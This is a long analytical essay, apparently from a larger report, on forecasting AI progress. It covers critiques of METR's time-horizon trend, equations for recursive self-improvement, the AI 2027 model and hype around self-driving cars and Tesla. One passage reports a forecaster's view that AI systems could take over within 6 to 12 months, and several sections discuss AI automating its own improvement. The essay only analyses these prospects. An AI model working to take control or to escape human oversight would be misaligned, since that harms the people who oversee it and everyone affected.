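
The comparison with COVID-19 also supports the other side, because nobody could tell from the early counts when cases would peak. METR's data were strong evidence against claims in 2025 that progress had already stopped, and a good reason to expect further gains over the next year or so, but they could not show how long the gains would last.

### A sigmoid fitted to the same data

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used METR's data to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. METR had rejected logistic curves because it saw no sign of growth slowing and because it is hard to estimate a curve's ceiling from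 early data.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each side measures error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so overestimating it by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error of the horizon itself, so the same overestimate is an error of two seconds for GPT-2 and more than two hours for GPT-5. The growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 therefore has almost no influence on their curve, which is largely determined by models released since 2024. On a linear axis, those models' horizons rise in roughly a straight line, like the middle of a logistic curve.

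The logistic curve fits far better than METR's exponential by squared error (27 against 340). Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair, because METR chose its exponential to minimise a different error and the logistic curve has an extra parameter to adjust.

The paper gives no number for the plateau, but it is easy to estimate because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. That puts the inflection point at about 100 minutes and the ceiling at about 200. According to METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in the data, was already at 162 minutes.

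Later models exceeded that 200-minute ceiling. METR had published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, before the paper appeared, but the paper does not include this model. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of the interval, five hours, is above the ceiling. METR measured Opus 4.6 on the enlarged suite, which tends to give recent models longer horizons. But if the ceiling rose by 55%, as GPT-5's estimate did, it would still be only a little over five hours, less than half the central estimate for Opus 4.6.

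Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which has held up better so far. It treats ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced this kind of training with o1 in September 2024. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the underlying model and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattens, so the measurements up to May do not test it. November's report of continued exponential gains counts against it, but that report used a changed set of tasks.

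The two-part model also does not fit well with METR's shorter doubling times since 2024. When several logistic curves are multiplied, as in Ge and colleagues' theorem, the percentage growth of the product can only fall, because each curve's percentage growth falls as it rises. Their fitted version can speed up for a while, because reasoning adds a boost to models that previously had none. Growth stays fast after that only if there is another advance on the scale of reasoning, and they say that curve fitting cannot predict whether one will come.

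Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are. They succeeded, although their own simple curve also turned out to be fragile.

### What the statistics can settle

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested the alternatives more evenly by fitting four curves to METR's results: steady exponential growth, two forms that can accelerate, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. Steady growth gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1) and predicted a one-month time horizon in September 2028. One of the accelerating curves reached it in November 2027, and the levelling curve almost never did. He concluded that the forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs about the curve's shape.

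Moss also claimed that METR overstates 80% horizons by a factor of about ten, because it ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. This claim is doubtful. A member of METR's team replied that its method already reflects that variation, and Moss withdrew part of his explanation. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

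The data can't separate the curves partly because there are so few long tasks. Only 14 of the original tasks take people between one and four hours, and the best models' horizons were in that range for most of 2025. One or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Developers also know the subjects of these tasks from published descriptions and could train on similar problems, whether or not they meant to improve their METR results. These are good reasons to distrust a comparison between two recent models, but much weaker objections to the trend since 2019, because a few lucky successes cannot produce a dozen doublings. Kwa and colleagues also found exponential growth on a separate set of programming problems, SWE-bench Verified, with an even shorter doubling time of about 70 days. They think that figure is probably too short, because the people who estimated the human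 times underestimated how long the easiest problems take.

The human times are uncertain too. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the enlarged suite that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the people METR did time were a very small and biased sample, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

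How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If every estimate of human time is ten times too long, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. At one doubling every four months, models would reach each level 13 months later than the chart implies. But if only the estimates for long tasks are too high, recent growth will look faster than it was. Kwa credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, with pointing out this risk.

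Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, listed many of these weaknesses in a January 2026 note for METR. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Using an ordinary average for the human times would raise them by about 25%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 varied tasks at each length, far more than METR has. He also said the choice of tasks might be biased, because benchmark designers tend to pick problems that models can't solve yet but might within a year or two. He still stood by the long-run slope of one doubling every six or seven months, which he considered the paper's most important result.

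The most thorough re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), examined 26 models on all 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

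Nguyen and Fithian's model predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach did, on all twelve measures they used. It changed the estimates most for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, and hardly affected the strongest ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons. If anything, their finding makes the gains of 2025 look more impressive than those of 2023 and 2024, because AI models were no longer passing through a range where longer tasks were hardly more difficult.

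### Why the vertical axis decides the answer

The same progress can look exponential, linear or S-shaped, depending on the unit of measurement. In the invented example below, a model's horizon doubles every four months. Its success rate follows METR's formula with β equal to 1, and its ability score rises one point with each doubling.

| Year | Ability score | Time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
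|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute | 2% |
| 1 | 3 | 8 minutes | 12% |
| 2 | 6 | 64 minutes | 52% |
| 3 | 9 | 8.5 hours | 90% |
| 4 | 12 | 68 hours | 99% |

All three columns describe the same model. The ability score rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, and the success rate follows an S-curve. Someone who saw only the last column could announce in year 4 that progress had stalled, even though the horizon had just grown eightfold again.

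In 2019, GPT-2 could do hardly any of the tasks in METR's suite that take a person more than a few seconds. The best models of early 2025 completed about half of the original tasks, and a year later models had nearly saturated even the enlarged suite. From then on, a chart of the percentage solved would have to flatten, however much the models improved. Converting the score to human time gives a scale with no upper limit, but once a model solves nearly every task, too few failures remain to locate its 50% point, and the horizon becomes very uncertain.

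Converting scores into time horizons turns steady gains into doublings because success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. Across the models in the original paper, the success rate dropped by an average of about 7 percentage points with each doubling of the time a human needs for the task. A model that gains 7 points at every task length can therefore handle tasks twice as long at the same success rate as before. If scores rise by 7 points every few months, the horizon doubles every few months.

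The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't use this conversion. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, using a statistical method that estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty together. Epoch reports that the best score has risen in a roughly straight line since 2024, by about 15 points a year, after rising more slowly before then. This doesn't contradict METR's exponential, because the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated abilities from METR's data without using human time as the unit, and then rescaled them, the results almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons.

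Neither index points nor human time is the natural unit for measuring AI ability. An index point has no meaning outside the index, and the analyst could stretch one end of the scale without making its predictions any worse. Human time has a meaning outside the test because employers pay for it by the hour, which is a good reason to prefer it when estimating how much work AI could take over. But a task that takes a person twice as long isn't always twice as difficult, as the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes shows. A claim that AI ability is growing exponentially or linearly is therefore incomplete without the unit.

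### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Lee points out that in most jobs, tasks depend on other tasks and other people, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the difference by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. This is the best evidence that the trend could carry over to ordinary work, though a computer could score even the messiest tasks.

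In another experiment, on real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the project well.

Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The trends were similar, but Kwa puts horizons for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, a lag of about two years at one doubling every four months. In some fields the method barely works, because the time a task takes people poorly predicts whether a model will succeed, as METR found for questions about videos.

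AI models look less capable in data from inside AI companies than they do on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam examined figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and found much shorter time horizons on real work than METR's chart suggests. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies, so the gap was widening. Four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder work as they come to trust the models, which would hide some of the improvement. Even so, the figures cover the kind of work people want to predict, and anyone who applies METR's doubling time to whole jobs has to explain them.

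METR's November update also found weaker results on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, but not on choosing a good research question, which a computer can't check.

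The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one people usually make. Since 2019, the length of self-contained software tasks that the best models can complete has doubled, on average, about every seven months or faster, and measurement errors are far too small to account for this growth. Nobody has shown that the growth follows a single law, or that ability in messier work doubles at the same rate.

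## What keeps AI progress going, and could it speed itself up into a singularity?

AI companies put several times more into their models each year than the year before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The leading laboratories doubled or tripled their staff each year between 2023 and 2025, and their revenue has roughly tripled each year.

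Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. If a developer can match last year's best model with a third of the computing, algorithmic efficiency has tripled in a year. That is a common estimate for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but published estimates vary widely. One team found that efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, while a 2026 estimate for the whole training process is tenfold a year.

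Growth in computing and improvements in algorithms multiply, so effective computing rises about 13-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that each doubling of effective computing adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. That comes to about 17 points a year, roughly ten from computing and seven from algorithms, which is close to the 15 that Epoch reports. This check isn't fully independent, because the 4.5 comes from the same index, but it suggests that growing inputs could produce the recent trend without any self-improvement.

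### How long can the inputs keep growing?

The supply of money and electricity can't support this pace of growth for another decade. If AI companies together earned $100 billion a year and that tripled annually, within seven years they would earn more than the whole world economy now produces. Or suppose the largest training run draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If training computing kept growing 4.5-fold a year while chips did 40% more computing per watt each year, a single run would need about 500 gigawatts in just over five years, roughly what the United States generates on average.

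Growth has to slow well before either point, but these sums leave room for several more doublings. The laboratories fund much of their spending with outside investment, so growth could slow sooner if investors lost confidence.

Slower growth in computing power would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers test new ideas by training models. By one estimate, OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a product.

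Opinions differ most about data and algorithms. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts that algorithms will run out of large gains, as happened with programs that sort lists. Those improved greatly between 1956 and 1959 and have improved only slightly since. A commenter replied that much more efficient algorithms must be possible, because people learn from far less text than AI models do. On data, Cunningham and colleagues cite some researchers who expect a shortage and others who think most algorithmic progress makes existing data go further.

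### When growth feeds on itself

Growing inputs can sustain exponential progress, but a singularity in the mathematical sense requires more. The models' own ability has to speed up their improvement, as Good assumed in 1965. The simplest equation for this is

dI/dt = c × I^p

Here, I is ability, dI/dt is how fast it rises, c is a constant, and p measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If p is 1, doubling ability doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If p is above 1, ability reaches infinity at a finite date.

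In the table, all three curves start at 1 with the same initial rate of growth.

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 16 | 57 |
| 6 | 21 | 64 | 7,400 |
| 7 | 30 | 128 | 44 million |

The third curve becomes infinite after 7.2 years, but after one year it is only 5% above the exponential, a gap much smaller than the error in measurements of AI ability.

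Doubling times show the same thing more simply. Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months and each later one takes 10% less time, which corresponds to a p of about 1.15. The total is

12 + 10.8 + 9.72 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.9) = 120 months

The first 22 doublings, a four-million-fold increase, take nine years, and infinitely many more happen in the tenth. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last (p of about 0.86), the first 22 take 71 years, and growth continues forever without becoming infinite at any finite time.

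### What the equation leaves out

In the first example, the hundredth doubling would take about 15 minutes. Nobody can design, train and test a new model in that time, let alone build a chip factory.

The philosopher Toby Ord made this objection precise in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The equation treats improvement as continuous, but each AI system has to finish its work before its successor can start. Ord calls the time one round takes the generation time. If generation time has a minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of ability. Ability can then grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite.

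A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. The next doubling takes them one year and the one after that six months, so they reach infinite speed after four years. If generation times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit and there is no singularity, however large each improvement is.

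In practice, the rounds of improvement vary enormously in length. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a better method of pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Ord thinks the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements unless the slower ones also progressed. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over research, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

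Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, raised a similar objection in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He thought AI was very unlikely to increase the speedup in AI progress from twofold to a hundredfold within a few years, given the time needed to train models. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* adds that most skills require practice on real problems, which takes time however fast the learner thinks.

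AI's abilities may also have a ceiling, set by algorithms, chips, training data or the unpredictability of the world. None of these limits makes rapid self-improvement safe. Ord points out that even if automation only made research ten times as fast, society would have to deal with a decade's progress every year.

### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey it published with Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated that their productivity had risen roughly fourfold. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated a 1.4- to twofold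 increase.

OpenAI's figures mostly show how much AI its researchers use. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. According to a chart that Willison (2026) reproduced, the median OpenAI researcher went from using almost no paid AI work in February to about $600 worth a day by late August. A company is unlikely to spend that much on something useless, but spending is a poor measure of what the researchers discovered.

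Lines of code are also a poor measure of discovery. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control". That was a fair objection to the code figures, but stronger evidence has appeared since.

In September 2026 Anthropic still found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that Anthropic later acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. METR then examined Anthropic's internal data. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's conclusion that progress had accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

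This is the best evidence so far that the feedback has a measurable effect. Its main weakness is that outsiders can't check it, because METR relied on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own index of ability. The 80% figure is also explicitly a guess.

Several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after the report. Paul Christiano, who had bet on progress in driverless cars coming about three years earlier than it did, said that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought that most of the changes were in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. He also asked why anyone had needed METR's visit to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace.

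### How strong is the loop?

A twofold speed-up is compatible with any value of p. If AI doubles the pace of research once and the effect then stops growing, progress becomes a steeper exponential. Acceleration can sustain itself only if each gain in ability speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next idea.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Even that would not guarantee a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues show that the speedup from full automation can still fade if ideas get harder to find faster than the automated researchers improve.

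They estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency that a given growth in research effort brings
- the increase in research effort that a given gain in ability brings
- the gain in ability that a given growth in algorithmic efficiency brings

If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or chips, which is the same as p above 1 for algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues set the first number at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and the third at 6.5, from Epoch's data. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a one-point rise on the Epoch index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the gain at about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much coding agents help them. That makes the loop about 60%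 as strong as it needs to be for progress to accelerate this way, though they think it is getting stronger.

Using a different published estimate reverses the result. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the first number is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort has probably grown faster than the economists assumed, given how much the laboratories now spend on coding agents, which would push the threshold back up. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calculation was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

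Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the economists' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. He argues that AI can still automate only short stretches of research, that each further gain takes more resources, and that the rate of progress had shown no sign of accelerating. METR's later report on Anthropic weakens the last point but not the other two. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

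A loop can also sustain itself for a while and then stall. Suppose a training run spends half its computing on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for the first, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt" and think it is likely, because AI is better at some parts of research than others.

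In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many researchers think it reaches only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements. Dwarkesh Patel also expects AI to find the easy improvements, but he draws a more dramatic conclusion, because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at sums to solving famous problems within about three years. Nobody has measured how many easy improvements are left.

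### The curve behind AI 2027

The best-known forecast to assume faster-than-exponential growth is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027, though that year was not any author's median forecast. Its timeline model estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

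One version of the model extends METR's time horizons, starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each of the two main forecasters gave about 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times add up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so on this curve the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years.

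A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model and its code in June 2025. He found that the date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, not on how capable AI is at the start. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years, the curve would get there before the end of 2029. Changing the 10% to 5% would move infinity from 45 months away to 90, yet the original model used a fixed 10% with no uncertainty.

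The model added the effect of AI speeding up AI research separately, even to the curve it called exponential, so the 10% didn't represent that effect. The forecasters justified the 10% by arguing that going from one-month to two-month tasks may be easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and that horizons had recently grown faster. titotal thought the first argument was undeveloped and the second was too weak to single out this curve. He showed that two faster-than-exponential curves fit METR's data almost equally well, though by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

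When he also ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research was moving about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated the effect of AI tools over roughly those years at 3–30%.

The authors replied that they preferred a second version, which estimates when AI will master a set of research tasks and then adds time for the remaining gaps. The choice of curve matters much less in that version. titotal countered that it relies on guesses about technology that does not exist yet, and that the simulation never used the curve the authors had fitted to the research tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the two forecasters, disagreed with titotal about method but accepted several corrections, agreeing that a widely shared graph did not represent the model and treating the 10% as uncertain in a revised version. His revised estimates were about two years later, with a median of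 2030 in the version he preferred.

titotal was right about the first version, where the assumed curve did most of the work. The problem also outlasted the corrections. When a reader set the equivalent parameter to plain exponential growth in the December 2025 model, its automated coder did not arrive until 2042.

However, an infinite horizon is less absurd than it sounds. Ord compares the time horizon to a machine's average time between failures, which becomes infinite once the machine is 100% reliable. By the same reasoning, a model with an infinite horizon would do METR's kind of task perfectly, but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

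### What would show that p exceeds 1?

Faster progress alone doesn't show that AI is speeding itself up, because the inputs are growing too. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, if enough people and machines are added. Its stricter criterion is that each system must help build a successor that needs less work to make an equally large improvement, or that makes a larger one with the same resources, and these gains must continue from one system to the next.

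To show that AI is speeding up its own progress, researchers would have to hold staff, chips and spending constant, or correct for their growth, and find that the growth rate in the equation still rises as the models improve. No published measurement shows this. METR's shorter doubling times since 2024 and Anthropic's faster pace both coincided with rapidly growing inputs. METR's report rules out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but the laboratories were also spending far more on running AI agents.

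Experiments could come closer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive, or running a trial to measure how much a more capable model adds to productivity. They also ask the laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

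Even a clear result above 1 would show only that progress was accelerating at the levels of ability tested. The acceleration might not continue at higher levels, so Ord also proposes that the laboratories report how long each generation of models takes to produce. If that time stopped falling at, say, three months, there could be no singularity, although a great deal could still change every three months.

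## Who gains from confident predictions, and how do they spread?

Companies that sell AI publish much of the evidence on how fast it is improving, and their executives make many of the boldest predictions. A predicted date that excites investors or recruits is worth money to a company long before anyone can check it. This incentive affects which predictions the public hears, but it doesn't make them wrong, and critics have incentives too.

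### How a promise gathers money and allies

In 2002, a group of researchers founded the Expectations Network to study how promises shape new technologies. They observed that early hype is often far out of proportion to what follows. In the field's best-known statement, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) argue that expectations not only describe the future but also attract investors and allies and define their roles. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, because it still needs funding and nobody can yet show that it is useful.

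The Dutch researchers Harro van Lente and Arie Rip studied how such promises become obligations. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, summarise the process as a cycle. It starts with a vague picture of a possible world. Once others accept the picture, they ask what the technology would have to do, and the answers become requirements. The requirements justify a funded project, whose results lead to a revised promise and another round. The gap between the promise and the technology does not necessarily narrow with each round.

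Self-driving cars fit the first half of this account well. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) draws on about 50 anonymous interviews with developers, researchers and others between 2019 and 2021. A university engineer said that when one company makes an aggressive claim, its competitors have to match it to avoid looking left behind. The chief executive of one start-up had chosen to automate only freeway driving, which is fairly predictable, and found that investors took this as an admission that its engineers weren't good. A cautious founder can therefore lose funding to a bolder one even if both privately expect the technology to be ready at the same time.

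Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist at University College London, writes in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* that companies whose investors look only a few years ahead "have little choice but to exaggerate". Google's self-driving car project had a richer and more patient owner, so it could be franker. In March 2016 Chris Urmson, who led the project, said that some people expected the technology in three years and others in thirty, and that it was "a bit of both".

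The second half of the account, that a promise binds the people who made it, fits self-driving cars less well. Ford funded work on its 2021 promise until Argo AI closed, then abandoned the promise. Musk has replaced each missed date with a new one. Tennant and Stilgoe warn that the obligation may fall on other people instead. One researcher told them his job would be much easier if everyone crossed the road at zebra crossings, and another thought self-driving required places where pedestrians are not allowed. So far, cities have changed little to accommodate the cars, and Waymo has instead brought its cars to places where they could operate.

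### Who is sure, and who doubts

While writing a history of American nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed that the officials who were committed to the missiles but only used the accuracy figures had the fewest doubts. Engineers who produced the figures knew how much judgment had gone into them and had some doubts. Outsiders who opposed the missiles, or favoured bombers, had the most. On a graph of doubt against distance from the work, the committed users sit in a trough. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect the people who know a technology best to trust it most.

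MacKenzie claims that insiders doubt more than the managers, investors and customers who depend on their work. This is often oversimplified to "insiders doubt most".

Tennant and Stilgoe found something similar in self-driving. A machine-learning researcher at one developer called the naive version of the "just use machine learning" view nonsense. A former employee of another company said that "a very naïve investor" would find it entirely convincing. Christiano consulted three people in the industry about his bet, and they also thought his odds were crazy. But some developers insisted even in private that enough data and computing would solve everything. Most of the interviews took place after companies had begun to retreat from their dates, so some of the doubt may have been hindsight.

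Jack Clark of Anthropic and others at companies that build large AI models expect faster progress than many outsiders do. This is not clear evidence against the certainty trough, because a co-founder who raises money and speaks in public is closer to MacKenzie's committed official than to his engineer. Staff predictions deserve to be taken seriously because staff may know of unreleased results, but they also call for care because many staff own shares. We can't tell from the certainty trough which consideration matters more.

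It can help to compare what a company tells different audiences. Stilgoe borrows the term "novelty trap" for a firm's need to sell its technology as revolutionary while persuading regulators that it is just another small step. A reporter described Tesla's driver-assistance software as a "giant leap toward full autonomy", while the company spoke of "baby steps" when regulators were looking into it.

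Tesla was still in that position ten years later. The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk's self-driving hype hits real-world traffic* (2026) quotes an email in which a Tesla lawyer told California regulators that the cars in its Bay Area service used software "not designed to operate without the presence and monitoring of a human driver". Customers booked those rides through the same robotaxi app as the driverless rides in Texas. A company risks more by misleading a regulator than by overexciting its shareholders, so the email is better evidence of what the cars could do than Tesla's statements to shareholders.

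### Does hype follow a cycle?

The consultancy Gartner has published its "hype cycle" chart since 1995. In the chart, expectations of a new technology rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", then climb a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where the technology is in mainstream use. Gartner's analysts use their judgment to place each technology on the curve and estimate how many years it will take to reach the plateau.

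Gartner put autonomous vehicles at the peak of its hype cycle in 2015 and estimated they were five to ten years away. In 2016 it placed them just past the peak and more than ten years away. The second estimate was better, since driverless taxis are still far from mainstream in late 2026. Stilgoe notes that a cynic could read the change as a sign that the technology's arrival keeps receding. He also cites the historian Jameson Wetmore, who found that people had described self-driving vehicles as "only 20 years away" for more than 60 years of the twentieth century.

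Hype and disappointment do occur, but the evidence that they follow a standard cycle is weak. Borup and Konrad describe expectations that collapse and then grow again, either unchanged or in a new form, and note that expectations can collapse several times in one field. In 2013 van Lente and two colleagues compared the hype around internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the peaks and troughs had quite different shapes.

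The venture investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved through the phases roughly as the curve implies. Many appeared on the chart for a single year. In 2024 The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despondency to wide use. Others spread without a slump, and about six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered.

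Promoters and sceptics both misuse the chart. A slump in expectations is not evidence that a technology will recover, though people who remember the internet's recovery after the dot-com crash may feel that it is. Excitement about AI today also doesn't mean that a slump must follow. The curve describes opinion, which can fall while a technology keeps improving.

### What a confident date is worth

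Autonomy makes up an unusually large part of Tesla's value. Ehsan put the company's market value at $1.68 trillion on 3 December 2026, about 196 times the profit that analysts expect for 2027, which implies a profit of roughly $8.6 billion. If investors paid 25 times that profit, which would be generous for a carmaker, Tesla would be worth about $215 billion. The other 87% of its market value depends on profits that Tesla does not yet make.

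Tesla's valuation does not rest on self-driving alone, because investors also hope for humanoid robots and a larger energy business. Some analysts attribute most of it to autonomy. In 2024, ARK Invest attributed nearly 90% of Tesla's projected 2029 value to robotaxis, though ARK owns Tesla shares and its founder, Cathie Wood, has long supported Musk. Musk said in 2022 that solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla being worth a lot of money and being worth "basically zero".

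Tesla's share price was high before its robotaxi service expanded. Tesla had 59 robotaxis in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, although Musk had said the previous autumn that Austin alone would have 500 or more by the end of 2025. The company's market value had reached new highs even though its car business had been shrinking for years. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told the paper that the Texas service seemed to be mostly a publicity move or a showcase for investors. The number of registered cars has since grown about thirtyfold, so his description no longer fits.

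Musk's pay depends on autonomy as well. The award that shareholders approved in November 2025 could give him stock worth about $1 trillion over ten years. It has twelve parts, and each requires Tesla to reach both a market value, starting at $2 trillion and ending at $8.5 trillion, and an operational target. Two of the operational targets concern autonomy:

- 10 million active subscriptions to Tesla's driving software
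- one million robotaxis in commercial operation, the number Musk had promised for 2020

Tesla had 1.74 million FSD subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). At that quarter's pace, it would need about eight more years to reach the target of 10 million. The software still requires a supervising driver, so Tesla could meet this target without making private cars driverless. More than 75% of North American buyers already take the software, so most of the growth has to come from countries that have yet to approve it.

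The award gives Musk a reason to make optimistic promises, because they can raise Tesla's market value, and a reason to keep them, because a speech cannot add robotaxis to the fleet. It doesn't penalise him for missing a year he named, as long as Tesla delivers the cars or signs up the subscribers within the award's ten years.

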